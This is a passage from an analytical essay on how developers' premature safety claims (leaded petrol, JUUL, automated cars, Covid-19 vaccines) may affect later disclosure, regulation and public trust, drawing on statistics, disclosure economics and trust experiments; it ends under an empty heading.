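# How premature safety claims by technology developers affect later safety governance

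## What a premature safety claim is and what it might do later

A premature safety claim is a public statement in which a developer calls a product safe with more confidence than the evidence at the time supports. It counts as premature whether or not the product later turns out to be safe. Developers tend to make these claims before outsiders can check them, and often before anyone has written rules for the product. The claims may affect safety governance, meaning the laws, regulators, company rules and reporting duties that a society uses to find and limit a technology's risks. It is an open question whether a developer that has made such a claim becomes less candid about later problems, whether the rules come out differently, and whether a later failure damages trust more than it otherwise would.

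Leaded petrol is an old example. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked General Motors whether anyone had considered how tetraethyl lead, its new anti-knock additive, would affect public health. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that GM had given the matter "very serious consideration". He conceded that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but still predicted that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, treats the letter as typical of a common mistake, taking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Midgley was writing to an official, so the letter is a borderline public statement, but his reasoning is the kind this section describes.

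Whether a safety claim is premature depends on the evidence available when the developer makes it. US consumer protection law uses the same test. Under the Federal Trade Commission's advertising policy (FTC, 1984), a firm needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, and later proof does not absolve the firm. For safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires stronger support, "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In practice, the FTC often considers a complaint inappropriate if the claim has since proved true, so a firm that guessed correctly may escape prosecution even though it broke the rule.

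A safety claim can be premature without being a lie. Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes, and some hold that a lie need not be false. But they largely agree, according to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, that liars assert something they disbelieve. Midgley may have believed every word he wrote. His stated confidence and the evidence he had, both in the letter, are enough to judge his assurance premature, but calling it a lie would require knowing what he believed. This is why internal files matter so much in cases such as thalidomide and OxyContin.

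A safety estimate can be wrong without being premature. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a brake will last ten years, has tests that justify 90%, and the brake fails in year six. She was wrong, but she did not overstate anything. The relevant standard is calibration, which is how closely a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated engineer who says "90%" will be wrong one time in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence about whether the original statement was reasonable.

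### Four forms of claim

According to congressional testimony, a representative of the e-cigarette company JUUL Labs told students during a school visit that JUUL was "totally safe" (an absolute claim) and "much safer than cigarettes" (a comparative one). The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and tobacco, cited this testimony in a 2019 warning letter. The comparative claim later gained some support. In July 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of five JUUL products, partly because many adult smokers in a two-year study had switched to them completely. The absolute claim gained no support, and the FDA warned in the same announcement that authorisation did not make the products safe, because no tobacco product is safe.

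In a procedural claim, the developer describes the care it takes. A carmaker might say that it tests under constant oversight, with a trained operator in every car. Even if this is accurate, the listener learns very little about how often the car would crash or how closely the operator watches the road.

The last form is the denial of a reported harm. In October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and dozens more fell ill. According to the European Environment Agency, the company maintained that no "perils existed in the use of this gas in automobiles". Nobody had gathered evidence for this claim. The company also changed the subject by offering reassurance about motorists when the reported harm was to factory workers.

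### How much evidence "safer than a human driver" needs

Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have all compared their automated cars with human drivers, and for deaths the evidence that such a comparison needs is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. If each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

Now ask how high p could be before a clean record of n miles became surprising, where "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the death rate. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note written with surgeons in mind, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

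*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, which brings the requirement to about 272 million miles.

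By the end of 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and killed nobody. Run in reverse, the formula divides three by 1.3 million, which gives about 230 deaths per 100 million miles. The mileage alone therefore could not statistically rule out a car some 200 times as deadly as a human driver, though nobody thought the cars were that bad.

Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a theoretical lower bound because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or four centuries for the same hundred cars. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The American average includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile, so leaving them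 out lowers the human rate and raises the number of miles needed. New software, or a move from empty highways to city streets, would violate the assumption that every mile carries the same risk.

Claims about more common harms can be tested with far fewer miles of driving. People suffered reported injuries at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to support a claim about injuries. A developer might therefore have good grounds for a claim about injuries and almost none for the same claim about deaths, but "safer than a human driver" does not distinguish between them. Even if the developer is honest and its car is excellent, the claim about deaths can remain premature for years.

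### Three hypotheses

Premature safety claims could lead to cover-ups, lax rules and public anger. These consequences are better considered separately, since any one could occur without the others.

The disclosure effect is the proposed effect of an early safety claim on how candidly the developer that made it later reports problems. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) describes a way to grade evidence from single cases. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, although passing proves little. In this case, the claim must have come before the decision about what to report, and the people deciding must have known about it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a hypothesis when found, although its absence does not refute it. An example would be a memo in which a manager argues against reporting a defect because the company has already promised that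 the product is safe. Finding that similar companies hid problems equally often, whether their early claims were cautious or confident, would count against the effect.

The regulatory effect is the influence of an early safety claim on the rules that governments later make, delay or enforce. The best evidence for it would be a regulator's own papers giving the developer's assurance as a reason to wait. Failing that, one could compare how fast similar jurisdictions acted when only some of them had heard the assurance. If they all moved at the same speed, that would be evidence against the effect. It is also uncertain whether a claim delays regulation or prompts it. JUUL's statements to students brought a federal warning letter. Leaded petrol is harder to classify. Despite industry assurances, New York State banned its sale after the 1924 deaths and the Surgeon General called a national conference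 in 1925, yet the United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s.

The trust effect concerns how much people believe the developer, its industry or its regulator after a failure. A fall in trust after an accident is weak evidence of this effect, because accidents lower trust anyway. If the effect exists, the same accident should lower trust more among people who heard a confident promise than among those who heard a cautious one. An equal or larger fall among those who heard the cautious promise would count against it.

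### Famous failures and the missing comparison

Most of what people know about premature safety claims comes from disasters, which is a problem because disasters don't reveal the confident safety claims that held up. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing in the European Environment Agency collection, point out that in every case study in its first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved needless, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner later reviewed 88 alleged examples and accepted four. Their review filled that gap, but safety claims that held up would need a separate list.

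*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had noticed that their governments repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Across a handful of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Geddes then added slow-growing economies, many of which had also repressed labour but had received little attention from these scholars. In this larger sample of developing countries, the figure dropped to 7%, and the slope was slightly negative.

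The same could be true here. Suppose 100 developers spoke confidently and 100 spoke cautiously, and ten in each group later hid a defect. The claims made no difference, yet a historian who collects scandals that began with a confident promise will find ten, and all of them will fit the theory. If almost every developer calls its product safe, almost every scandal will have followed such a promise. Geddes adds that a pattern in selected cases may still hold in general, but those cases cannot establish that it does. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that historians cannot escape the problem by disclaiming any interest in generalising. It also warns that scholars often disagree about the right frame of comparison. For example, they might disagree about whether to compare a boastful carmaker with a modest carmaker or with a modest drug company.

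The other obstacle is that, even with a perfect sample, nobody can observe what Standard Oil would have done in 1925 if it had said in 1924 that it did not know whether leaded petrol was safe. Researchers have to approximate the missing case by randomly assigning people to read a confident or a cautious announcement, or by looking for a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some firms or people but not others.

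### Rival causes

The most obvious alternative explanation is the harm itself. When a company's product kills people, the public loses faith in the company and legislators act against it, whatever its advertisements promised. Separating the effect of the safety claim from the effect of the harm requires comparing failures of similar severity.

The effects of concealment are harder to separate from those of a premature safety claim. General Motors paid for the US Bureau of Mines to test tetraethyl lead on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, required the Bureau to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" and to submit drafts for "comments, criticism and approval". Anyone who learned of this had reason to distrust both the company and the Bureau, even without an earlier claim that the additive was safe. The order of events helps a little, because secrecy that began before a safety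 claim cannot have resulted from it. A hurry to sell may also lead a company both to overstate safety and to conceal information, in which case the claim is a symptom of that hurry.

Weak regulation can delay rules even if developers' early promises had no effect. According to earlier work cited by Hansen and Tickner, agencies prefer not to acknowledge a hazard because the public will then expect action and the industry may accuse them of creating hysteria. A fair test of whether early promises delay regulation would therefore compare how quickly the same agency acted on products with and without such promises.

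Fear of liability may be the most serious rival to the disclosure effect. Tee Guidotti, in the same European Environment Agency collection, discusses Brush Wellman, the main American producer of beryllium, a metal whose dust causes lung disease. The company first maintained that a workplace limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre was adequate. As evidence against the limit grew, admitting the problem became harder, because a late admission would have meant that the company had stalled while more workers fell ill. Guidotti attributes much of the company's behaviour to lawsuits and penalties, although it also looks trapped by its own early position. He argues that companies change course when they can afford to. His example is the American cigarette maker Liggett & Myers, which in 1996 broke with the rest of its industry, settled cases and accepted that smoking is addictive, because it saw a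 chance to reduce its legal risk. If he is right about its motive, decades of industry denial did not stop the company from changing its position once that became cheaper.

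## Theories of why an early claim might bind its maker and its regulator

The trust effect follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose the public thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is well calibrated, meaning that its products fail as often as it says they will. If it is badly calibrated, its products fail 20% of the time, whatever it announces. The developer then launches a product, which fails.

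In odds, 80% is 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(failure | well calibrated) / P(failure | badly calibrated).

If the developer had put the risk at 1%, the public's odds that it is well calibrated are now 4 × 0.01/0.20 = 0.2, or a 17% chance. If it had said 10%, the odds are 4 × 0.10/0.20 = 2, or 67%. The failure is the same in both cases, so the 50-point gap comes entirely from what the developer said beforehand.

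| Announced risk | Trust after a failure | Trust after a success | Successes in a row needed after a failure to regain 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 83% | 15 |
| 10% | 67% | 82% | 6 |

If the product works, the bold claim therefore adds almost nothing to trust in the developer. It may still win the developer customers or a permit, which the example leaves out.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that badly calibrated developers' products fail 20% of the time. If they failed only 2% of the time, the bold developer would keep 67% of the public's trust after a failure. The example also assumes that both developers start at 80%, but listeners may judge a speaker by the announcement itself. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, hypothesise that admitting uncertainty reduces trust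 more when the evidence agrees with what listeners already believe. If so, the cautious developer might start with less trust than the bold one.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people lose trust much faster than they gain it. Slovic and colleagues had shown participants 45 statements, some good and some bad, about how a nuclear power plant was run, and asked how each would change their trust in the managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a re-analysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation was that accidents and lies are distinct events, whereas a day of safe operation hardly registers as one. Bayes' rule predicts a similar asymmetry,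 since even a badly run plant gets through most days without an accident.

Eiser and White suspected that the asymmetry came partly from the choice of nuclear power, which many people already disliked. They describe an experiment in which participants read twelve invented news items, six good and six bad, about either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. Among food additives, bad news about colourings outweighed good news only for people who already disliked colourings, while good news about vitamins tended to outweigh bad.

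Other surveys also found that earlier attitudes matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys that both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference. Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) did find Slovic's asymmetry among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food, but that technology also had many opponents. Eiser happened to survey attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident. When he and his colleagues went back to the same people, opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

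This means the effect could also be the opposite of the one in the Bayesian example. If a confident promise makes people like a product, they may excuse its first failure. The studies of good and bad news cannot settle the matter because they did not vary what the managers had promised beforehand. Experiments on confident announcements come closer to settling it.

### Why silence should look bad

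Economists have an argument that companies will disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose many ladder makers have verified safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. If none of them publishes its score, buyers assume each maker scores 50, so every maker above 50 has a reason to publish. Once they do, buyers know that the rest are below 50 and assume 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst maker has nothing to gain by publishing.

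Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In his model, a salesman may withhold facts but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Vague claims don't help, because a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it barely exceeds it. Among buyers this sceptical, a premature safety claim would do little for its maker, and buyers would still assume the worst if the maker later withheld facts.

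Real buyers are in a weaker position. Milgrom assumed that buyers could check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left open the case where they could not. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. His answer was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information. In the ladder market, buyers cannot tell a silent maker with a terrible score from one that never ran the test.

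How many will hide? Let q be the chance that a maker has no test result. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate an equation from Jung and Kwon, who developed Dye's idea in 1988. If disclosure is free, it reduces to

q(E(x) − τ) = (1 − q) ∫₀^τ F(x) dx.

Here E(x) is the average score, F(x) is the share of scores below x, and τ is the score below which a tested maker stays silent. Untested makers raise the average quality of the silent group, makers with bad results lower it, and τ is the score at which these two effects balance. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is τ = √q/(1 + √q). If half the makers are untested, tested makers hide scores below about 41 out of 100. Even if only a tenth are untested, tested makers can still hide scores below 24.

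An early safety claim could make a developer either more or less likely to disclose its safety results later. A developer that says "we have tested this extensively and it is safe" reveals that it has results, which makes later silence more suspicious. But some listeners may simply believe the claim. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* shows in a model that if a small fraction of consumers always buy as if the product were very safe, profits rise for safer and less safe products alike, and firms have less reason to disclose voluntarily. The effect on disclosure may therefore depend on how gullible the developer expects its audience to be.

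In practice unravelling often stops early. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, gives the example of nutrition labels, which makers of healthy foods volunteer and makers of unhealthy ones often leave off. It adds that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. But Bertomeu and colleagues found that managers volunteered more bad news in earnings forecasts than the classic models allow. They explain this by supposing that disclosure costs vary between firms and are hidden from outsiders.

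Some reasons to withhold a safety warning have nothing to do with earlier promises. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders patch their systems, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up. In the model, laboratories with the most advanced projects lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. If those laboratories also tend to make the boldest safety claims, a researcher could easily conclude that the claims made them withhold warnings, when the cause was fear of rivals.

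### Not looking

Dye assumed that some managers have information and others do not. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let firms decide whether to test. Voluntary disclosure encourages testing because a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Firms test less under mandatory disclosure because they must also publish results that hurt them. Either system can be better for society. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation, so information about the risk no longer affects what they buy.

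Liability law can discourage firms from studying the harms of their products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, points out that American courts required victims of slow-acting poisons to produce research linking the product to their illness. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research but had the least reason to. A firm that ran no studies could generally avoid liability, while one that looked for long-term harm might produce evidence that plaintiffs could use against it. Wagner reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. In a 2004 article, Wagner extended the argument to regulation and added that firms will also pay to discredit public research when the stakes are high.

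Fear of liability can discourage a company from investigating hazards, and a safety claim plausibly strengthens that incentive. If a company calls its product safe and then finds a hazard, a plaintiff's lawyer can use both the finding and the earlier claim against it. The simplest protection is never to commission the study, or to have lawyers review it first, as Meta did with some of its research. The incentive would exist even if the company had made no safety claim. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect those who report a risk from some of the legal consequences. If fear of liability is the main reason companies stay silent, safe harbours should help developers whether their safety claims were bold or cautious.

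### Defending an earlier decision

In the 1970s the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play a manager allocating research money between a company's divisions. Some chose which division to back, while others took over after someone else had chosen. When the division did badly, the students who had picked it gave it more money than those who had inherited it. Staw called this escalation of commitment and attributed it to a need to justify the first decision. An executive who has vouched for a product might similarly stay silent about an ambiguous defect report because they sincerely believe it is reassuring.

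Staw's well-known result has not replicated consistently. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) describes a replication in which 365 participants showed no escalation and instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists that failure alongside one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Staw's students were also spending imaginary money and had made no public promise, so applying his result to safety claims is a guess, though a reasonable one.

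Staw's theory implies that whoever made the first decision should not make the next one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

People may also reward stubbornness. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, report three experiments with 3,888 participants and conclude that decision-makers who escalate their commitment are "trusted and trustworthy". If the public reads persistence as good character, an executive could, without any self-deception, defend a doubtful safety claim for the sake of reputation.

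### Why rules may come late

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a dilemma that regulators face with any new technology. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Automated cars are a hard case because a company whose fleet can quickly cover the miles needed to support a claim about deaths is already a large business with passengers who rely on it.

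An early safety claim matters here because the developer offers it as an answer when nobody yet knows whether the technology is safe and it would still be easy to regulate. But regulators face Collingridge's dilemma even if the developer says nothing. The half-century or so that passed before the United States began to phase out leaded petrol is therefore poor evidence that the early assurances influenced regulation, however bad they were. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, which suggests that better evidence would be a regulator giving up a trial period, an expiring licence or a reporting duty because the developer had vouched for the product.

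Sociologists of expectations trace the problem back to the promises themselves. In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Once funders and officials accept the promise, they write it into their plans, and other people make plans that depend on theirs. Moore's law, a standard example, began as a forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers came to treat it as a timetable, partly because each expected its rivals to keep to it.

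A safety claim could become difficult to revise in the same way. Suppose a transport ministry accepts that automated cars will cut road deaths and builds that reduction into its road safety targets. A stricter test would then threaten the ministry's targets as well as the developer's launch date, so officials would have a reason to defend a claim they did not make. Unlike the entrenchment in Collingridge's dilemma, this can happen before any cars are sold. It can also work against the developer, because a ministry that has counted on fewer deaths may insist that the developer achieve the reduction.

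### Claims that discipline their makers

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" in public debate, including debate in the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions in the late eighteenth century. A speaker who wants something for selfish reasons usually has to defend it in public by appealing to a general principle. If the principle later becomes inconvenient, the speaker must either stick to it or look like an opportunist. Even insincere words can therefore improve behaviour if people remember them and the speaker minds being caught.

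Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen make a similar case for companies in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR). They argue that a gap between what a company says and what it does can be useful, because announcing ideals it does not yet meet gives its staff and critics a standard to hold it to. If companies could describe only what they had already achieved, they might say less and attempt less.

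Early safety claims can also help governance, which is a serious objection to the idea that they weaken it. If a developer has never said anything about safety, its critics have nothing to quote, and its engineers have less to appeal to when they ask for more time. Punishing every overstatement could lead companies across the industry to say nothing about safety.

The argument works best for claims that outsiders can check. A journalist can see whether a carmaker has kept a promise to put a trained operator in every test car, but critics may have to wait years for statistics to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Until then, a promise of fewer deaths may be no more than safetywashing, which means overstating how safe a company or its product is, or how committed the company is to safety. It also matters whether the claim is an aspiration or a statement of fact. A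 company that falls short of "we will make this safe" can respond by trying harder, but one that has said "this is safe" must first admit that it was wrong, which its lawyers may advise against.

### Where the theories disagree

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same company, but they lead to different expectations in cases that researchers can observe.

| What to compare | One expectation | A rival expectation |
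|---|---|---|
| The same failure after a bold and a cautious promise | Bayes' rule: trust falls further after the bold one | Prior attitudes: a promise that won people over softens the fall |
| Defect reports before and after the executive who made the claim leaves | Escalation: the successor is more candid | Liability: little changes, since victims can still sue the company |
| Defect reports before and after a grant of legal protection | Liability: candour improves | Escalation: little changes while the same people are in charge |
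| Developers that advertise their testing and developers that do not | Dye's theory: the advertisers hide less, because outsiders know they have results | Escalation: the advertisers defend their product harder |
| Claims that outsiders can check and claims they cannot | Elster's theory: conduct improves mainly after the checkable ones | Escalation: makers grow defensive after both |
| Delays in regulation before a product is in wide use | Sociology of expectations: longer where officials have planned around a promise | Collingridge's dilemma: similar with or without a promise, because nobody can yet see the harm |

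Company archives offer another way to test these explanations of silence, because each implies different records. If Wagner is right, the important studies will be missing because nobody commissioned them. If Dye is right, the archives will contain finished studies that managers understood but withheld. If Staw is right, the studies will also exist, but with optimistic summaries written by people who had already told the public that the product was safe.

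## Controlled experiments on confident and cautious announcements

The most direct tests of the trust effect are two-stage experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to hear either a confident or a cautious announcement, then give everyone the same bad news. Several of these experiments were about Covid-19 vaccines, which governments had to announce while much about them was still unknown.

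### Bad news about a vaccine

In November 2020, before real vaccine effectiveness figures were widely known, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group was told that the vaccine was "60% effective", that it would significantly drive down infections and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other was told that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that, according to the most reliable new research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

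Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally, so the confident wording had won nothing. Afterwards, trust was lower in the group that had heard the confident version, by d = 0.34. Cohen's d expresses a gap between two groups in units of the spread of individual answers:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation.

An effect of d = 0.34 means that a randomly chosen person who heard the cautious version would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.55, or from about 53% to 65% of the time. The interval excludes zero, but the effect is modest and far smaller than the 50-point gap in the Bayesian example. The groups differed less in their willingness to have the vaccine (d = 0.20), and that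 difference could have been chance (p = 0.072).

Trust also fell considerably among people who had heard the cautious version. The published test statistics imply that it fell by a little over 60% as much as in the confident group, so on these figures more than half of the confident speaker's loss would have happened even with a cautious announcement. Someone who saw only the confident announcement and the later drop in trust could easily have blamed the announcement for all of it.

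The cautious representative was also wrong, since the later figure of 40% lay outside the stated range of 50% to 70%, yet participants were still more forgiving of this representative than of the confident one. Unlike the confident announcement, the cautious one gave a range, explained the range and used words like "hopefully", and Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences. A speaker may only have to sound careful, in which case a developer could gain some protection by adding a few hedges without any better evidence.

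*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, tested a statement closer to a premature safety claim than statements about vaccine effectiveness are. Its 800 participants read a public health authority's statement that a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. One version admitted no uncertainty. The others admitted some, either without a reason or with one of two reasons: the estimate was imprecise, or the authority had not accounted for every patient. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. Trust in the authority fell less when it had admitted uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

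Charlotte Dries, who led the work, was cautious about it in an Undark interview, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). The participants were mostly young and educated, and she called the setup "very artificial". She said it sounded reasonable that franker officials could have prevented some of the distrust during the pandemic, but that her study could not show it. She also argued that trust is the wrong target. She drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between the trust an audience gives and the trustworthiness of the speaker, and said that trusting an untrustworthy speaker does harm. By that standard, a developer that learned to hedge skilfully but still tested poorly would have made things worse.

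### The manufacturer as speaker

In both of those experiments, an official made the announcement. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, it came from the manufacturer. The researchers surveyed 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020, some of whom read safety figures for a hypothetical vaccine. The manufacturer told them, "Our tests show that the vaccine is safe", and said that just 2 people in 10,000 developed serious side effects. One group read only this. A second group also read that the true number probably lay between 1 and 6, and a third read that range and the reasons for it, such as the company having followed its volunteers for only a few weeks. The manufacturer later revised the figure to 6 in 10,000. Other participants went through the same steps with effectiveness, which the manufacturer first put at 90%, with a range of 83% to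 97%, and then revised to 83%.

This design is cleaner than the one Batteux and her colleagues used because the best estimate is the same in every version, so only the stated uncertainty varies, and the bad news falls at the edge of the range instead of beyond it. However, the researchers report only what people thought of the vaccine and whether they would take it, not how much they trusted the manufacturer.

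At first, neither version of the range made people less willing to have the vaccine. The only sign of harm was that the range with reasons lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 6, a result on the border of statistical significance. The table shows, in points on the same scale, how much more willing people who saw a range were to have the vaccine than people who saw a single figure.

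| Figures shown | Wording | Before the bad news | After the bad news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Range | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Effectiveness | Range with reasons | +0.01 | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Safety | Range | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| Safety | Range with reasons | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.07 |

The last column, calculated before rounding, best measures how much the range reduced the impact of the bad news, because part of the final gap existed before that news. Only the two changes for effectiveness are statistically significant. Even the largest final gap, 0.28 points, corresponds to a d of only about 0.16.

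Stedtnitz and colleagues' explanation is that a range prepares people for disappointment. Of those who had seen only "90%", 84% said the vaccine was now less effective than the manufacturer had told them before. 61% of those who had seen the range said the same, as did 57% of those who had also seen the reasons.

The safety results are more relevant here, but weaker. The rate of serious side effects had tripled from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of those who had seen only the original figure thought the vaccine was about as safe as they had expected, perhaps because both rates sound tiny. The manufacturer also helped its case by describing the new rate as "a tiny, tiny proportion". A death or a recall would be harder to overlook, so the experiment may understate the effect of a serious safety failure.

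A result in the appendix bears on why developers make blunt claims. Participants who read no figures were more willing to have the vaccine than those who read about side effects, by 0.67 points compared with the single-figure group and 0.51 points compared with the range group. Mentioning side effects reduced willingness even when the message said they were rare, and giving a range did not reduce it further. Developers may therefore have a marketing reason to leave side effects out. Even the most confident message in this experiment was fairly candid, because it gave a rate of serious side effects. No participant read a claim as bare as JUUL's "totally safe", which came with no such rate.

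The evidence outside vaccines is more limited. Batteux and her colleagues cite earlier work in which people were shown a terrorist attack and the forecasts that preceded it. They judged forecasters who had admitted uncertainty to be more credible and less to blame. But researchers studying geological forecasts found no evidence that certain and uncertain forecasts lost different amounts of credibility when something unlikely happened.

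### Experiments in which caution did harm

Other experiments seem to show that caution backfires. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), researchers at the University of Amsterdam asked 946 Dutch participants to imagine a severe headache that existing medicines could not relieve. Some read that a new medicine would be effective, while others read that its effectiveness was uncertain because there was little evidence, because experts disagreed, or because it worked only under certain conditions. People who read the confident message thought the medicine more effective and were more inclined to take it. The reason given for the uncertainty made no difference to these answers or to how credible people found the message.

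The cautious messages lowered people's estimate of the medicine, as they should have if the evidence was weak. People have more reason to take a medicine if they hear that it will work than if they hear that it might not, so it is hard to see this as a failure of candour. The experiment does show that candour has a commercial cost, because a developer that admits its evidence is uncertain will probably sell less, whatever happens to its reputation.

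*To Vaccinate or Not?*, a study of Covid-19 vaccine messages by Nicole Kelp, Jessica Witt and Gayathri Sivakumar, was less encouraging. It found that a highly uncertain message made people less accepting of vaccination, especially those who were already reluctant. Stedtnitz and colleagues object that the two messages differed in more than uncertainty. The confident one gave impressive numbers, including "100% effective" against severe cases, while the uncertain one gave none and used statements such as that "most" vaccinated people did not become infected. Readers may have been reacting to the vagueness, or to a vaccine that sounded worse.

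In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The old text said there was no link, which a large body of research supports. The new text said studies had not ruled one out. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. Readers of the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. According to *Words matter*, a report by the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, they also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy-based reasoning, and the effect was similar whatever their politics.

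The old CDC text's confidence matched the evidence, and nothing in the experiment later proved it wrong, so it was not a premature safety claim. The result therefore only appears to reverse the trust effect, even though the confident speaker kept more trust. The new text was badly calibrated because it expressed far more doubt than the research supports. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the study's authors, says in University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that such wording can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers do not object to openness about uncertainty as such.

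The new text also said that studies supporting a link "have been ignored by health authorities". An agency that makes this accusation can expect to lose some trust for that alone, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of expressing doubt.

### Are vague words to blame?

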